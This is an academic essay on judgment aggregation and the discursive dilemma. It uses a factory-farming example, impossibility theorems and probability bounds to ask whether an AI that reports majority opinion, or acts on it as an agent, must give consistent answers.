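# Whether an AI That Reports Majority Opinion Must Be Consistent

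## How consistent people produce an inconsistent majority

Judgment aggregation, a field on the border of philosophy, economics and law, studies how to combine people's answers to several connected questions into one set of answers for the group. The field grew out of the fact that a group that takes the majority answer to each question separately can contradict itself, even if each member's answers are consistent. A language model that always gave the majority's answer would sometimes contradict itself for the same reason, and it is not obvious that this would be a fault.

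Take three propositions about farming:

- p: Any practice that causes great suffering for a small benefit is wrong.
- q: Factory farming is a practice that causes great suffering for a small benefit.
- r: Factory farming is wrong.

Suppose a population is divided into three camps. Camp A accepts all three propositions. Camp B accepts only p. Its members agree that a practice is wrong if it causes great suffering for a small benefit, but they think cheap meat is a large benefit, and they see nothing else wrong with factory farming. Camp C accepts only q. Its members agree that factory farming causes great suffering for a small benefit, but they deny that this is always enough to make a practice wrong.

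| | Size of camp | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| Camp B | 30% | yes | no | no |
| Camp C | 30% | no | yes | no |
| Share accepting | | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Majority answer | | yes | yes | no |

Each camp's answers are consistent, meaning that all three could be true together. But the majority accepts p and q and rejects r, which is inconsistent because p and q together entail r.

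The majority is inconsistent because too few people accept both p and q, which the separate shares of 70%, 70% and 40% do not show. Two groups of 70% must overlap by at least 40 percentage points, and in this population they overlap by exactly that much. If the same 70% had accepted both p and q, at least 70% would have accepted r, and the majority would have been consistent. So the shares for p and q are not enough to determine whether the majority contradicts itself. That also requires the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs in the same person.

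### From the courtroom to the general problem

The modern discussion began with *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), which criticized legal theory for treating judging as a solitary act, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. Kornhauser and Sager also distinguished preferences from judgments, and the later literature depends on this distinction. Two people can differ over whether they prefer meat or fish without either being wrong, but if one judges that meat is the healthier food and the other that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and each has a reason to think again. On this view, judges are making judgments rather than expressing preferences, and so are people who disagree about factory farming.

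*Unpacking the Court* describes a criminal appeal in which a defendant asks three judges to overturn a conviction, arguing that the jury heard a coerced confession and that jury selection was discriminatory. Either ground would be enough. Judge A accepts only the confession ground, Judge B accepts only the jury selection ground, and Judge C accepts neither. Two of the three judges would therefore overturn the conviction. But if the court votes on each ground separately, each loses by two votes to one and the conviction stands. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result unfair to the defendant, though they saw some merit in voting on each ground, because a court that agrees on its reasons can more easily treat similar cases alike.

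Most later writers use a breach-of-contract case instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces to Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both conditions, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. Majorities find that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, and a majority also finds the defendant not liable. The name "doctrinal paradox" refers to this conflict between two ways of reaching a verdict, by voting on the conditions or by voting on liability. (The observation itself is older: the encyclopedia's entry mentions Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.)

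Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article argues that a court of consistent judges is always consistent, but its disagreement with the account above is mostly about wording. They call a court consistent if it does not adopt contradictory rules, and they test this by asking whether it would decide the same case the same way again. A majority passes that test easily as long as nobody changes their mind. If the farming population were surveyed again next week, the figures would again be 70%, 70% and 40%, and the majority's answers still could not all be true. Kornhauser and Sager say that a panel may instead lack coherence, meaning that its decisions on different matters may not fit together as parts of one view. Later writers apply the word "consistency" to a set of answers taken together, and in that sense consistent judges can make up an inconsistent court.

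*Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001) extends the problem beyond the courtroom. In its example, employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, and their votes fall in the same pattern as in the contract case. The employees apply no legal doctrine. They are only trying to judge as a group on the basis of reasons, which is why Pettit calls the problem "discursive". He prefers "dilemma" to "paradox" because nothing strictly paradoxical has happened, and the group has two options that each have a drawback. It can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its answers consistent and risk overruling most of its members on one question.

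This changed the subject as well as widening the range of cases. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that the lawyers had worried about a clash between two methods of deciding, whereas the discursive dilemma concerns a contradiction within the whole set of propositions that the group accepts. The distinction between premises and conclusion then no longer matters. Mongin thinks dropping it may be a questionable simplification for courts, where the law dictates an order of reasoning. Moral opinion seems to have no such fixed order. Some people start from p and q and conclude that factory farming is wrong. Others are so sure that it is not wrong that they take this as a reason to doubt p.

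### Why it takes three propositions

Only some sets of connected questions carry this risk. According to List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, inconsistent majorities are possible when the questions include a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members. Logicians call a set of propositions minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true together but removing any one makes the rest consistent. The set containing p, q and not-r is an example. Removing p leaves two propositions that Camp C believes, removing q leaves two that Camp B believes, and removing not-r leaves two that Camp A believes.

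Consistent people cannot produce an inconsistent majority view with only two propositions. Any two majorities of the same population overlap, because each contains more than half of the people. If two contradictory propositions each had majority support, at least one person would therefore accept both and be inconsistent.

With three propositions, each pair of majorities must still overlap, but there may be nobody who belongs to all three. Any minimally inconsistent set of three propositions produces the problem if the population splits into three equal camps and each camp rejects a different proposition while accepting the other two. Each camp is consistent, because the set is consistent without the proposition that camp rejects, but every proposition has the support of two thirds of the population.

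Consistency limits how large these majorities can be. Each consistent person must reject at least one member of the set, so the percentages of people rejecting each member must add up to at least 100. In the farming example, 30% reject p, 30% reject q and 40% reject not-r (that is, they accept r), which adds up to exactly 100. If more than two thirds of people accepted each of p, q and not-r, someone would have to be inconsistent. The limit rises with the number of premises. For a minimally inconsistent set of k propositions it is (k − 1)/k, so with nine premises, 90% of people could accept each premise and 90% could reject the conclusion.

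A majority can even accept every condition for a conclusion that nobody supports. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) add a third condition to the workplace example, that employees can bear the loss of pay. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so each condition wins by two votes to one, but all three vote against the sacrifice that the conditions jointly support.

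### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that this difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. Suppose the n members of a group accept the sets of propositions J₁, …, Jₙ, and a rule F turns these into one set for the group. A set is complete if, for every proposition in question, it contains either that proposition or its negation, and D is the collection of all complete and consistent sets. The theorem concerns four conditions on F.

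- Universal domain: the rule has to work whatever the members think, provided that each member's answers are complete and consistent. In symbols, the domain of F is Dⁿ.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which opinions. F(J₁, …, Jₙ) stays the same under any reordering of J₁, …, Jₙ.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. So there is a single function f, with values 0 and 1, such that the group accepts a proposition φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 if not.
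- Complete and consistent output: F(J₁, …, Jₙ) always belongs to D.

If the group has at least two members, and the questions include two independent propositions P and Q along with their conjunction "P and Q", then no rule satisfies all four conditions. (The 2002 article adds a requirement of deductive closure, because it defines consistency only as not accepting a proposition together with its negation. With the stronger definition used here the extra requirement is redundant.)

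In the proof, anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, so two propositions with equally many supporters must receive the same verdict. Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, and the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-P, not-Q and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. The argument extends to any larger odd number of people because they can be added in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. In an even-sized group, half may accept "P and Q" and half reject it. The proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept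 both or neither.

This theorem would apply directly to a survey that asked about p, q and "p and q". The original three farming propositions do not include a conjunction, but a later theorem by Dietrich and List, which List describes, applies to them for groups of three or more people. It excludes every rule except those that copy or reverse one person's answers, and anonymity excludes those too.

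Because the theorem assumes universal domain, it is a claim about the worst case. Any rule with the other properties fails on some combination of opinions, but how often real opinions combine that way is an empirical question that the theorem does not address. Groups can still be consistent if they give up one of the conditions besides consistency, and several procedures do this. The theorem also covers only acceptance and rejection. List and Pettit explicitly set aside degrees of confidence, so it does not apply to somebody who thinks p is about 70% likely.

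Systematicity has attracted the most doubt of the conditions. List and Pettit themselves call it demanding, and Mongin remarks that it "has little to say for itself except that many voting rules satisfy it". Later theorems use a weaker condition, independence, which allows different rules for different propositions but still requires the group's answer on each proposition to depend only on members' answers on that proposition. If the questions have dense enough logical connections and the group must also respect unanimous opinion, dictatorship is still the only possibility.

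The farming propositions are not connected densely enough for that. One possible rule accepts p only if everyone does, q only if everyone does, and r if anyone does. It never produces a contradiction, because whenever it accepts p and q, everyone accepts both and therefore accepts r, so the rule accepts r too. But applied to the three camps, it rejects p, rejects q and accepts r. That is the opposite of the majority view on all three questions, and nobody in the population holds that combination. Consistency alone is evidently a poor guide to what people think.

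The theorem also assumes that the group's answers ought to be consistent. List and Pettit argue for this by looking at what groups do with their answers. They imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier announcements now bear on the decision. List and Pettit say that inconsistent judgments could hardly guide action. This is a good reason for a party that hopes to govern to be consistent, but a pollster who asked the public the same three questions would not have to act on the answers.

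### The same answers from a poll, an advisor and an agent

If we ask a language model about p, q and r in turn, and it gives the majority answer each time, it answers yes, yes and no.

If people are using the model as a poll, its answers are wrong only if they misstate what the population thinks. These answers don't, because most people do accept p, most accept q and most reject r. Changing the answer on r to yes would make the answers consistent, but it would misreport what most people think about r. A poll needs something like what Kornhauser and Sager called fit, which a representative body has when it reproduces the decision that the people it represents would reach. They distinguished this from accuracy, which a body has when it gets the right answer.

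People who ask the model for advice presumably want accurate answers, because they will use them to decide what to believe or do. If the model presents its three answers as true, at least one of them must be false. Someone who asks only about p and q, and draws the obvious conclusion, will decide that factory farming is wrong, while someone who asks about r directly will be told that it is not. This is a fault in an advisor only if people who rely on the answers end up worse informed, or make worse decisions, than they otherwise would.

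An agent acts on its own answers. Suppose the model does the purchasing for a chain of canteens, with instructions to avoid suppliers whose practices are wrong. On Monday it reasons from p and q and cancels a contract with a factory farm, but on Thursday it relies on its answer on r and signs the contract again. The model would be at fault because it undoes its own work and cannot carry out its instructions. It is harder to say whether a model that only reports or advises can be at fault for the same three answers.

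## Reporting an opinion and holding it

Someone who says "Factory farming is wrong" endorses that proposition, which means they put it forward as true and others can ask them to defend it. If they say "Most people think factory farming is wrong", they are giving a report. The report is true or false depending on what people think, so a survey could settle it without anyone looking into farming.

In the three-camp population of the farming example, it is true that most people accept p, most accept q, and most reject r. These three reports must be consistent, because such a population could exist. The claims p, q and not-r cannot all be true, but someone who only reports what most people think has asserted none of them.

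A majority for p and a majority for q do not guarantee a majority for "p and q", so the contradiction does not spread to the reports. In the example, 70% accept p and 70% accept q, but only 40% accept both. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, retell an illustration by the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan: if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, it follows only that some have both. However, someone who endorses p and endorses q can hardly refuse to endorse "p and q", or to accept r once they see that it follows.

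Everyday wording can hide the difference. The sentence "Most people think that causing great suffering for a small benefit is wrong, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming is not wrong" could mean that each opinion has a majority, perhaps a different one each time, or that a single majority holds all three. Logicians call this a difference of scope, because "most people think" can apply to each opinion separately or to the whole list. For the three camps, the first reading is true and the second is false, since nobody in them holds all three opinions. A model could write this sentence with every figure right and still leave readers believing that most people contradict themselves.

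### What a set of reports has to satisfy

Reports can also conflict with each other. Suppose a model says that 70% of people accept p, 70% accept q and 20% accept r. Two groups of 70% overlap by at least 40 percentage points, and consistent people in the overlap also accept r (assuming they have an opinion on it), so the share for r must be at least 40%. In general:

share(r) ≥ share(p) + share(q) − 1

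No population of consistent people fits the model's figures. The three camps, at 70%, 70% and 40%, are exactly at the limit of what is consistent, so overstating the share for p by one point would make the figures impossible.

According to Mueller and Pearl, George Boole published the bound behind this calculation in 1854 and credited it to De Morgan, and Maurice Fréchet showed in 1935 that no tighter bound can be derived from the separate shares alone. Charles Stanhope had already built a machine that computed the bound. The user pushed in one slide from the left and another from the right, each as far as its share of the full width, and read off the overlap.

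The floor drops as the number of premises grows. For n premises, it is the sum of their shares minus (n − 1), so if 90% of people accept each of ten premises, the floor for the conclusion is zero. The farming case has no matching ceiling, because people can think factory farming wrong for reasons unrelated to p or q. The breach-of-contract case does have a ceiling, because a defendant is liable only if both conditions hold. If 70% of a large panel accepted each condition, between 40% and 70% would find the defendant liable.

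A model that gives percentages is easier to catch in an inconsistency than one that only says "most", because two bare majorities guarantee only that somebody accepts both propositions, which leaves the third report almost unconstrained. Checking each percentage against a poll can still miss a conflict, since small errors on separate questions can add up to a set of percentages that cannot all be true. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares a model's predictions with real survey answers one question at a time. How well models reproduce combinations of answers is a separate empirical question.

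### When the respondents contradict themselves

A careful survey could find that 70% of respondents accept p, 70% accept q and only 20% accept r. At least 40% would then accept both premises, so at least 20% would accept p and q without accepting r. The survey's reports would still be consistent with one another, because a population can include inconsistent people. So when figures break the bound, either the figures are wrong or some of the people are inconsistent.

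Figures that respect the bound don't show that people are consistent. This population has the same shares as the three camps:

| | Size of group | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | yes | yes | no |
| Group 2 | 10% | yes | no | yes |
| Group 3 | 10% | no | yes | yes |
| Group 4 | 20% | no | no | yes |
| Share accepting | | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Here 60% of people contradict themselves, and a poll that published only the bottom row would give no hint of it.

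The best-known real case concerns public budgets. *Americans on the FY 2020 Federal Budget* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and colleagues, 2019) describes a pattern in standard American polls: majorities want a smaller deficit, majorities favour cuts in very few areas of spending, and majorities show little interest in higher taxes. If we set aside economic growth and other sources of revenue, a government cannot cut its deficit without spending less or taxing more. Polls could show this pattern even if each person's views were consistent, since one camp might want to cut spending, another to raise taxes, and a third to live with the deficit. Alternatively, many individuals might want a smaller deficit without spending cuts or higher taxes.

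National totals can't show which of these explanations is right, and partial figures about individuals may not either. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025), in *What Are the Economic Consequences of Aligning Policies with Public Opinion?*, used surveys from many countries in which people mostly wanted more spending on health, education, pensions, policing and the environment, even though they were told that "much more" might require a tax increase. Of the individual respondents, 49.2% would not raise taxes on any income group, and another 42.4% would raise them only on people with high incomes. These figures don't show how many of the 49.2% also wanted more spending, or whether they would have been content to borrow. Borrowing matters here because someone can consistently want lower taxes, more spending and a larger deficit, though that may be unwise.

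Studies of individuals generally find less contradiction than the totals suggest. Welch, in *The "more for less" paradox*, surveyed over 900 people in one state and found moderate support for the idea that those who wanted more spending would pay for it in other ways, such as moving money from elsewhere in the budget. Fewer people wanted a "free lunch" than a comparison of the totals implied. Hansen (1998), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance*, examined individuals' budget preferences separately from the ways institutions combine them, and found those preferences "remarkably well structured".

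Some people do ask for more than they are willing to fund. *Why Some Want Something for Nothing* (Goubin, Jacques and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a Norwegian survey, economic vulnerability largely explained who wanted both higher spending and lower taxes. Low income, little education and a sense of economic risk raised people's demand for welfare and lowered their support for taxation. Goubin and colleagues think this may be a rational response to vulnerability. It may well be, in the sense that these people would gain from getting both, but a government still could not give everyone both without borrowing.

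To find out where a majority inconsistency comes from, a researcher has to ask the same people every question in the set and count how many give the whole inconsistent combination of answers. The researcher can then leave those people out and recalculate the majorities. If the contradiction remains, aggregation is enough to produce it. It remains in the three camps, because nobody there gives the whole inconsistent combination. In the population in the table, leaving out Group 1 removes it, because everybody else accepts r, while only a quarter of them accept p and only a quarter accept q.

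The wording of the questions can create inconsistency too. Kull and colleagues attribute the budget pattern to polls that ask each question in isolation. Lindqvist and colleagues point to experiments in which people generally managed to balance a budget using an interactive tool. They suspect that these people worked out what they wanted only while doing the exercise. If so, the exercise shows that people can form consistent views about a budget, but not that they already had them.

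### Shares as probabilities

When everyone is consistent, the shares obey all the rules of probability, which is a much stronger constraint than the single bound. Let vᵢ(x) be 1 if person i accepts proposition x and 0 if not. If x and y cannot both be true, a consistent person accepts at most one of them, and a person with complete opinions accepts "x or y" exactly when they accept one of the two. So vᵢ(x or y) = vᵢ(x) + vᵢ(y). Everyone also gives a tautology the value 1. Each vᵢ therefore follows the rules of probability, and is the probability function of somebody who is certain about everything.

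The share accepting x is the average of these values over all n people:

share(x) = (v₁(x) + … + vₙ(x)) / n

If the addition rule holds for each person, it holds for the average, and the average value of a tautology is still 1. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani 2015) proves the general result for groups whose members have complete and consistent opinions.

This averaging is a simple case of linear pooling, which *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines as a weighted average of people's probabilities, with fixed weights that add up to one. If three climate experts put the chance of some amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, equal weights give 0.5. Unequal weights also produce a proper probability function, as long as each person's weight stays the same across questions.

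If the weights change from question to question, the resulting shares may not form a probability function. Suppose a model picks up opinion on p mainly from text by Camp B, and opinion on q mainly from text by Camp C. If it weights the camps 10% for A, 80% for B and 10% for C on p, the share for p is 90%. Swapping the weights of B and C for q gives 90% again. If the model weights the camps correctly on r, it gets 40%, but shares of 90% for both p and q require at least 80% for r. No population of consistent people could have these three shares, even though everyone in the three camps is consistent.

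With stable weights, one person could coherently hold the farming shares as degrees of confidence, being 70% sure of p, 70% sure of q and 40% sure of r. The contradiction appears only when each number above one half becomes a yes and each number below it becomes a no, which gives yes to p, yes to q and no to r. Cariani points out that majority voting is equivalent to forming the shares and then converting them in this way.

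Philosophers know the same difficulty as the lottery paradox. Each ticket in a large, fair lottery will almost certainly lose. Someone who accepts "this ticket will lose" for each ticket and combines those beliefs will conclude that no ticket wins, although they know that one will. Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that voters can correspond to the possible outcomes of the lottery. In Cariani's five-person version, each person accepts a different one of five propositions and rejects the other four, so 80% reject each proposition, but everyone agrees that at least one is true.

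The lottery paradox requires two steps: accepting whatever passes a threshold, and accepting the conjunction of everything one has accepted. An AI that reports the share of people who hold each opinion takes neither step. An AI that reports which opinions a majority holds takes the first, with a threshold of one half, but does not claim that any majority accepts the conjunction. If it endorses those opinions, it also takes the second step. Replacing the threshold with a more sophisticated rule does not easily avoid the paradox, because *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List 2018) proves that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs meets four plausible conditions.

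The fact that 70% of people accept p doesn't make p 70% likely to be true. Dietrich and List argue in their 2014 article that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as a way to get at the truth. Shares also don't change as one person's beliefs would, even when they are coherent both before and after new evidence arrives. Suppose the evidence convinces everybody of q. Camp B already accepts p, so its members now accept r as well, and the share for r rises from 40% to 70%. A single person who began with the farming shares as degrees of confidence, and then learned q, would instead raise their confidence in r to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

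### Cases near the line

Speakers often leave it unclear whether they are reporting or endorsing. Imagine that a council publishes a summary of a public consultation under the heading "What residents think", and that the summary states p, q and not-r without repeating "most residents say" each time. The heading makes these reports. One can check this by asking what would lead the council to correct them. If the council had miscounted the responses, it should change the summary. If a new study showed that q was false but residents still believed it, the summary could stand. Now suppose someone copies the three sentences into a leaflet of advice for shoppers and leaves out the heading. The words are the same, but the leaflet puts them forward as true and contradicts itself. (Chatbots often answer without any such heading, which makes their statements harder to classify.)

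"It is widely agreed that p" literally reports what people believe, so it can be true even if p is false. But people usually say it to give others a reason to believe p, and a speaker who thought p was false would normally be expected to add "wrongly". If a model reports that p, q and not-r are each widely agreed, it has not contradicted itself, but a listener who defers to the majority each time ends up with three beliefs that cannot all be true. The listener took the step from report to endorsement, though the model's wording gave some encouragement. The model could have prevented this by adding that only 40% of people accept both p and q. Replacing "agreed" with "recognised" removes the ambiguity, because "it is widely recognised that p" implies that p is true. A model that used this phrase for all three propositions would contradict itself.

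A poll used to set policy is harder to classify, because the pollster only reports opinion but the government acts on it. Lindqvist and colleagues measured how closely changes in spending followed what each public had said it wanted. Moving from no match to a perfect match was associated with a fall in the government's operating balance of about 2.2% of GDP. They don't claim that public opinion caused the policies. Even if the polls were perfectly accurate, the deficit would still grow, because the government adopted popular answers that did not add up to a balanced budget.

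A pollster who knows how a government will use the results has good reason to ask about trade-offs and to publish how the answers combine, but not to alter any of them. This changes if the law makes each result binding, as in a series of referendums. Announcing that a majority wants a smaller deficit, no spending cuts and no tax rises then gives the government three instructions that it cannot carry out together.

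## Why agents are required to be coherent

A government that tries to obey contradictory majorities is bound to fail, even though a pollster can report them all correctly. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) helps explain the difference. It describes an agent as having representations of how things are, motivations concerning how things should be, and a capacity to process the two and act on them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) calls this a functional model, which covers only the basic mechanics of agency. People meet these conditions by having beliefs and desires and acting on them. The AI model that buys food for a chain of canteens could meet them with a file of judgments about suppliers, an instruction to avoid those whose practices are wrong, and the power to sign contracts.

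A system must also perform these functions well enough. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out List and Pettit's standards: an agent should reliably form true beliefs from the available evidence, act as its attitudes recommend, and have attitudes that fit one another. These standards rest on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if we can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. This method fails if the canteen buyer accepts p, q and not-r. From p and q we would predict that it will drop the factory farm, but from not-r that it has no objection to the farm, so we would not know what it will do even if we knew all its judgments.

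The buyer's managers would have practical complaints as well. Its judgments support incompatible actions, so it cancels a contract on Monday and signs it again on Thursday. If it notices both recommendations at once, it may stall, and the old contract might then renew by default. A farmer considering building new barns to supply the canteens would be unwise to rely on its promises, since nobody can tell which judgment it will act on when the barns are ready. These complaints have little to do with truth, since a buyer that was consistent but wrong about factory farming would still be a dependable customer.

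### Choices that lose money for certain

Decision theorists have a more exact way to show how incoherence harms an agent. They look for a "Dutch book", a set of bets that the agent would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens.

This example uses the breach-of-contract case because nobody could settle a bet on whether factory farming is wrong. Of a large panel of lawyers, 70% think there was a valid contract, 70% think the defendant broke it, and 40% think the defendant is liable. Someone offers three tickets to a fund that trades on lawsuits. One pays €1 if the court finds that there was a contract, another pays €1 if it finds that the defendant broke it, and the third pays €1 if it finds that the defendant is not liable. Because the fund treats each majority answer as certain, it buys all three at 90 cents each, for a total of €2.70. At most two of the tickets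 can pay out, so the fund loses at least 70 cents.

The fund got into trouble by treating 70% as certainty. If it had used the panel's percentages as prices, it would have paid 70, 70 and 60 cents, or €2 in total, and broken even unless the court found neither a contract nor a breach, which nobody on the panel expects.

The Dutch-book argument also applies to changes of mind. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) extend it to decision-making by groups whose members share values but not opinions. By this argument, such a group should update by conditionalization, which means that after learning q, its probability for r should equal its earlier probability for r given q. Shares of opinion do not generally behave this way. If everyone on the panel learned that the defendant broke the contract, the share for liability would rise to 70%, as it did for r in the farming example,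 rather than the 57% that conditionalization gives.

A rival who knows this can take advantage of a fund that sets its prices by the shares. Before the court rules on the breach, the rival buys a liability ticket from the fund for 57 cents, with a refund if there was no breach. If the court finds a breach, the fund values the ticket at 70 cents and buys it back, which gives the rival 13 cents. The rival also spends 3 cents on a ticket that pays 10 cents if there was no breach, which is a fair price by the fund's own figures. The rival gains about 10 cents if there was a breach and 7 cents if there wasn't.

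These arguments depend on the agent taking each bet on its own merits without checking how the bets add up. They also depend on someone knowing the agent's opinions and being able to profit from them, though a badly designed series of decisions might do similar damage without such a person.

Most importantly, exploitation arguments assume that a single agent bears all the losses. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern discuss the philosopher David Christensen's point that separate people also face bad consequences if their opinions fail to cohere. Suppose a wife thinks rain is 70% likely and her husband thinks it is 30% likely. A bookmaker can sell her a €1 ticket on rain for 70 cents and sell him a €1 ticket on dry weather for 70 cents, and the household will lose 40 cents whatever the weather. It doesn't follow that either of them is irrational. Easwaran and Stern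 agree with Christensen that there is no general rational pressure on one person's degrees of confidence to cohere with another's. So the exploitation argument gives the fund a reason to make its judgments coherent, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with a population whose majority opinions conflict.

### Is coherence only a sign of something else?

It is not obvious that coherence matters in itself, even for a single person. Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which concerns how attitudes fit together, from substantive rationality, which concerns whether there are good reasons for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* illustrates the difference with astrology. When we call belief in astrology irrational, we probably mean that the evidence is against it, and we needn't assume that believers contradict themselves.

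The philosopher Niko Kolodny has explored the possibility that there are no requirements of coherence as such, and that we are only ever required to respond correctly to reasons. He offers an error theory, which tries to explain why people would believe in requirements that do not exist. Suppose somebody believes both that there was a valid contract and that there was not. The evidence can't be good enough for both beliefs, so we can tell without looking at it that at least one of them is unjustified. On Kolodny's view, it is easy to mistake the incoherence, which is a reliable sign of a fault, for the fault itself. Giving up whichever belief the evidence supports would make the person coherent, but it would not be an improvement.

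If Kolodny is right, an AI should respond correctly to the reasons bearing on each question, and its answers will then be consistent without any separate effort to make them so.

### Buchak and Pettit's reply

Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit argue in *Reasons and Rationality* (2015) that coherence is not a by-product for groups. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some groups are agents and make judgments of their own.
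2. A group's reasons for and against a proposition come from its members' judgments on that proposition.
3. So a group responds correctly to its reasons if it accepts what most members accept and rejects what most members reject.
4. Majorities of consistent members can contradict one another.
5. So a group can respond correctly to its members on every proposition and still be incoherent.
6. A group agent must be coherent to function as an agent.
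7. So coherence is a separate demand on group agents, over and above responding to reasons.

Premise 4 is a mathematical fact, and step 5 follows from premises 3 and 4. A defender of Kolodny therefore has to dispute the existence of group agents, the account of their reasons, or the claim that coherence is a separate demand.

Moen denies that groups are agents. He points out that the discursive dilemma assumes that members vote sincerely, though they often have a motive not to. Suppose the three farming camps belong to a cooperative that votes on p and q and treats r as settled if both pass. If everyone votes honestly, both pass, and the cooperative condemns factory farming although 60% of its members disagree. Camp B can prevent this by voting against p, even though its members believe it. Support for p then falls to 40%, so the cooperative rejects p, accepts q and has no grounds for r.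 Anyone who treated the cooperative as an agent would conclude that it doubts p, although 70% of its members believe p. Moen thinks we can understand such results only by looking at the members and what they want.

If we follow Moen, we have to give up explanations that appeal to what a company or a court believes, and he thinks we would be better off without them. But this reply does not help with the canteen buyer. If its only evidence about p, q and r is how many people accept each of them, the buyer could contradict itself by following the majority every time, just as a group could, and we can't treat it as merely a crowd of strategic voters.

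A more promising reply is that the group's reasons are connected. If 60% of members reject r, this counts against "p and q" as well as against r, so a group that looks at all its members' opinions may not have sufficient reason to accept p, q and not-r. The group then has to overrule a majority, and the votes alone don't determine which one. It could give up not-r because that has the smallest majority, or p because it considers moral principles the least reliable judgments. Buchak and Pettit could also ask why opinions on r should count against p unless the group's answers already have to fit together. Kolodny's defender can fairly answer that p, q and not-r cannot all be true, whether or not the group is required to be coherent.

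Some people might go further and say that the group's real reasons are its members' evidence, and that their votes are only a crude summary of it. That is plausible for a committee of engineers who can pool their measurements. But someone then has to assess the evidence, so the group is no longer just following its members' opinions. It is also unclear what evidence the members would pool if they disagreed about a moral principle.

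The remaining option is to accept that the group must be coherent but to say that this too is a response to reasons. The group cannot pursue its goals with contradictory judgments, so it has a practical reason to resolve them, perhaps by the straw-vote procedure that List and Pettit describe. This seems right, but it gives up much of what made Kolodny's view attractive, because the practical reason is not evidence for or against p, q or r. If the group accepts r in order to be able to act, the fact that 60% reject r is still as good a reason against it as before. The group must now achieve coherence in addition to following its evidence. This version also implies that a system without goals of its own, such as an opinion poll, has no such reason to be coherent.

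### Reasonable people with inconsistent beliefs

A different objection to Premise 6 is that even individuals can be inconsistent without being irrational. The lottery and preface paradoxes are examples. In the preface paradox, an author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true. Yet if the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only about 5%, so she has excellent grounds for believing each claim and for believing that at least one is false.

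Buchak and Pettit give their own example, which needs only two claims. Suppose a person believes whatever is at least 0.6 likely on the evidence. Two independent claims each have a probability of 0.6, so the person believes both. Their conjunction has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its negation has a probability of 0.64, and the person believes that too. Each belief has enough support, but the three are inconsistent.

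This case is a problem for Kolodny's explanation because the person's inconsistency is not a sign that any belief lacks sufficient evidence. It also weakens the reply that a group's reasons are connected, since a single set of probabilities takes everything into account and still supports each belief. (The farming shares work the same way.) On the other hand, if one person can reasonably have inconsistent beliefs, it is no longer clear why groups can't.

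One possible answer is that the person does not have to act on the beliefs as if they were certain. The author can believe every claim in her book and still ask the publisher for an errata page. Someone who believes that a lottery ticket will lose can still refuse to give it away. Both act on their degrees of confidence, which are coherent. An agent that treated its yes-or-no beliefs as settled and acted on them alone could still fall into the fund's trap. So the paradoxes seem to show that an agent can tolerate inconsistent beliefs if something else coherent guides its actions. The canteen buyer could do this by treating r as 40% likely on both Monday and Thursday, and deciding in advance how much risk of wrongdoing to accept.

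### A weaker standard for beliefs

If consistency is too much to ask of reasonable beliefs, perhaps we can still require a weaker form of coherence. *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*, by Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, applies a standard based on counting errors to both individuals and groups. A set of yes-or-no judgments fails this standard if some other set of judgments on the same propositions would contain fewer errors in at least one possible situation and would not contain more in any.

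Suppose someone believes that Ann will win a race outright and also that Beth will. If either of them wins, one belief is false, and if a third runner wins, both are. Someone who denied both claims would make one error if Ann or Beth won and none if a third runner did, so the two beliefs fail the standard. Every consistent set of beliefs passes, as do some inconsistent ones. A consistent set passes because there is a possible situation in which it contains no errors and any rival set contains at least one.

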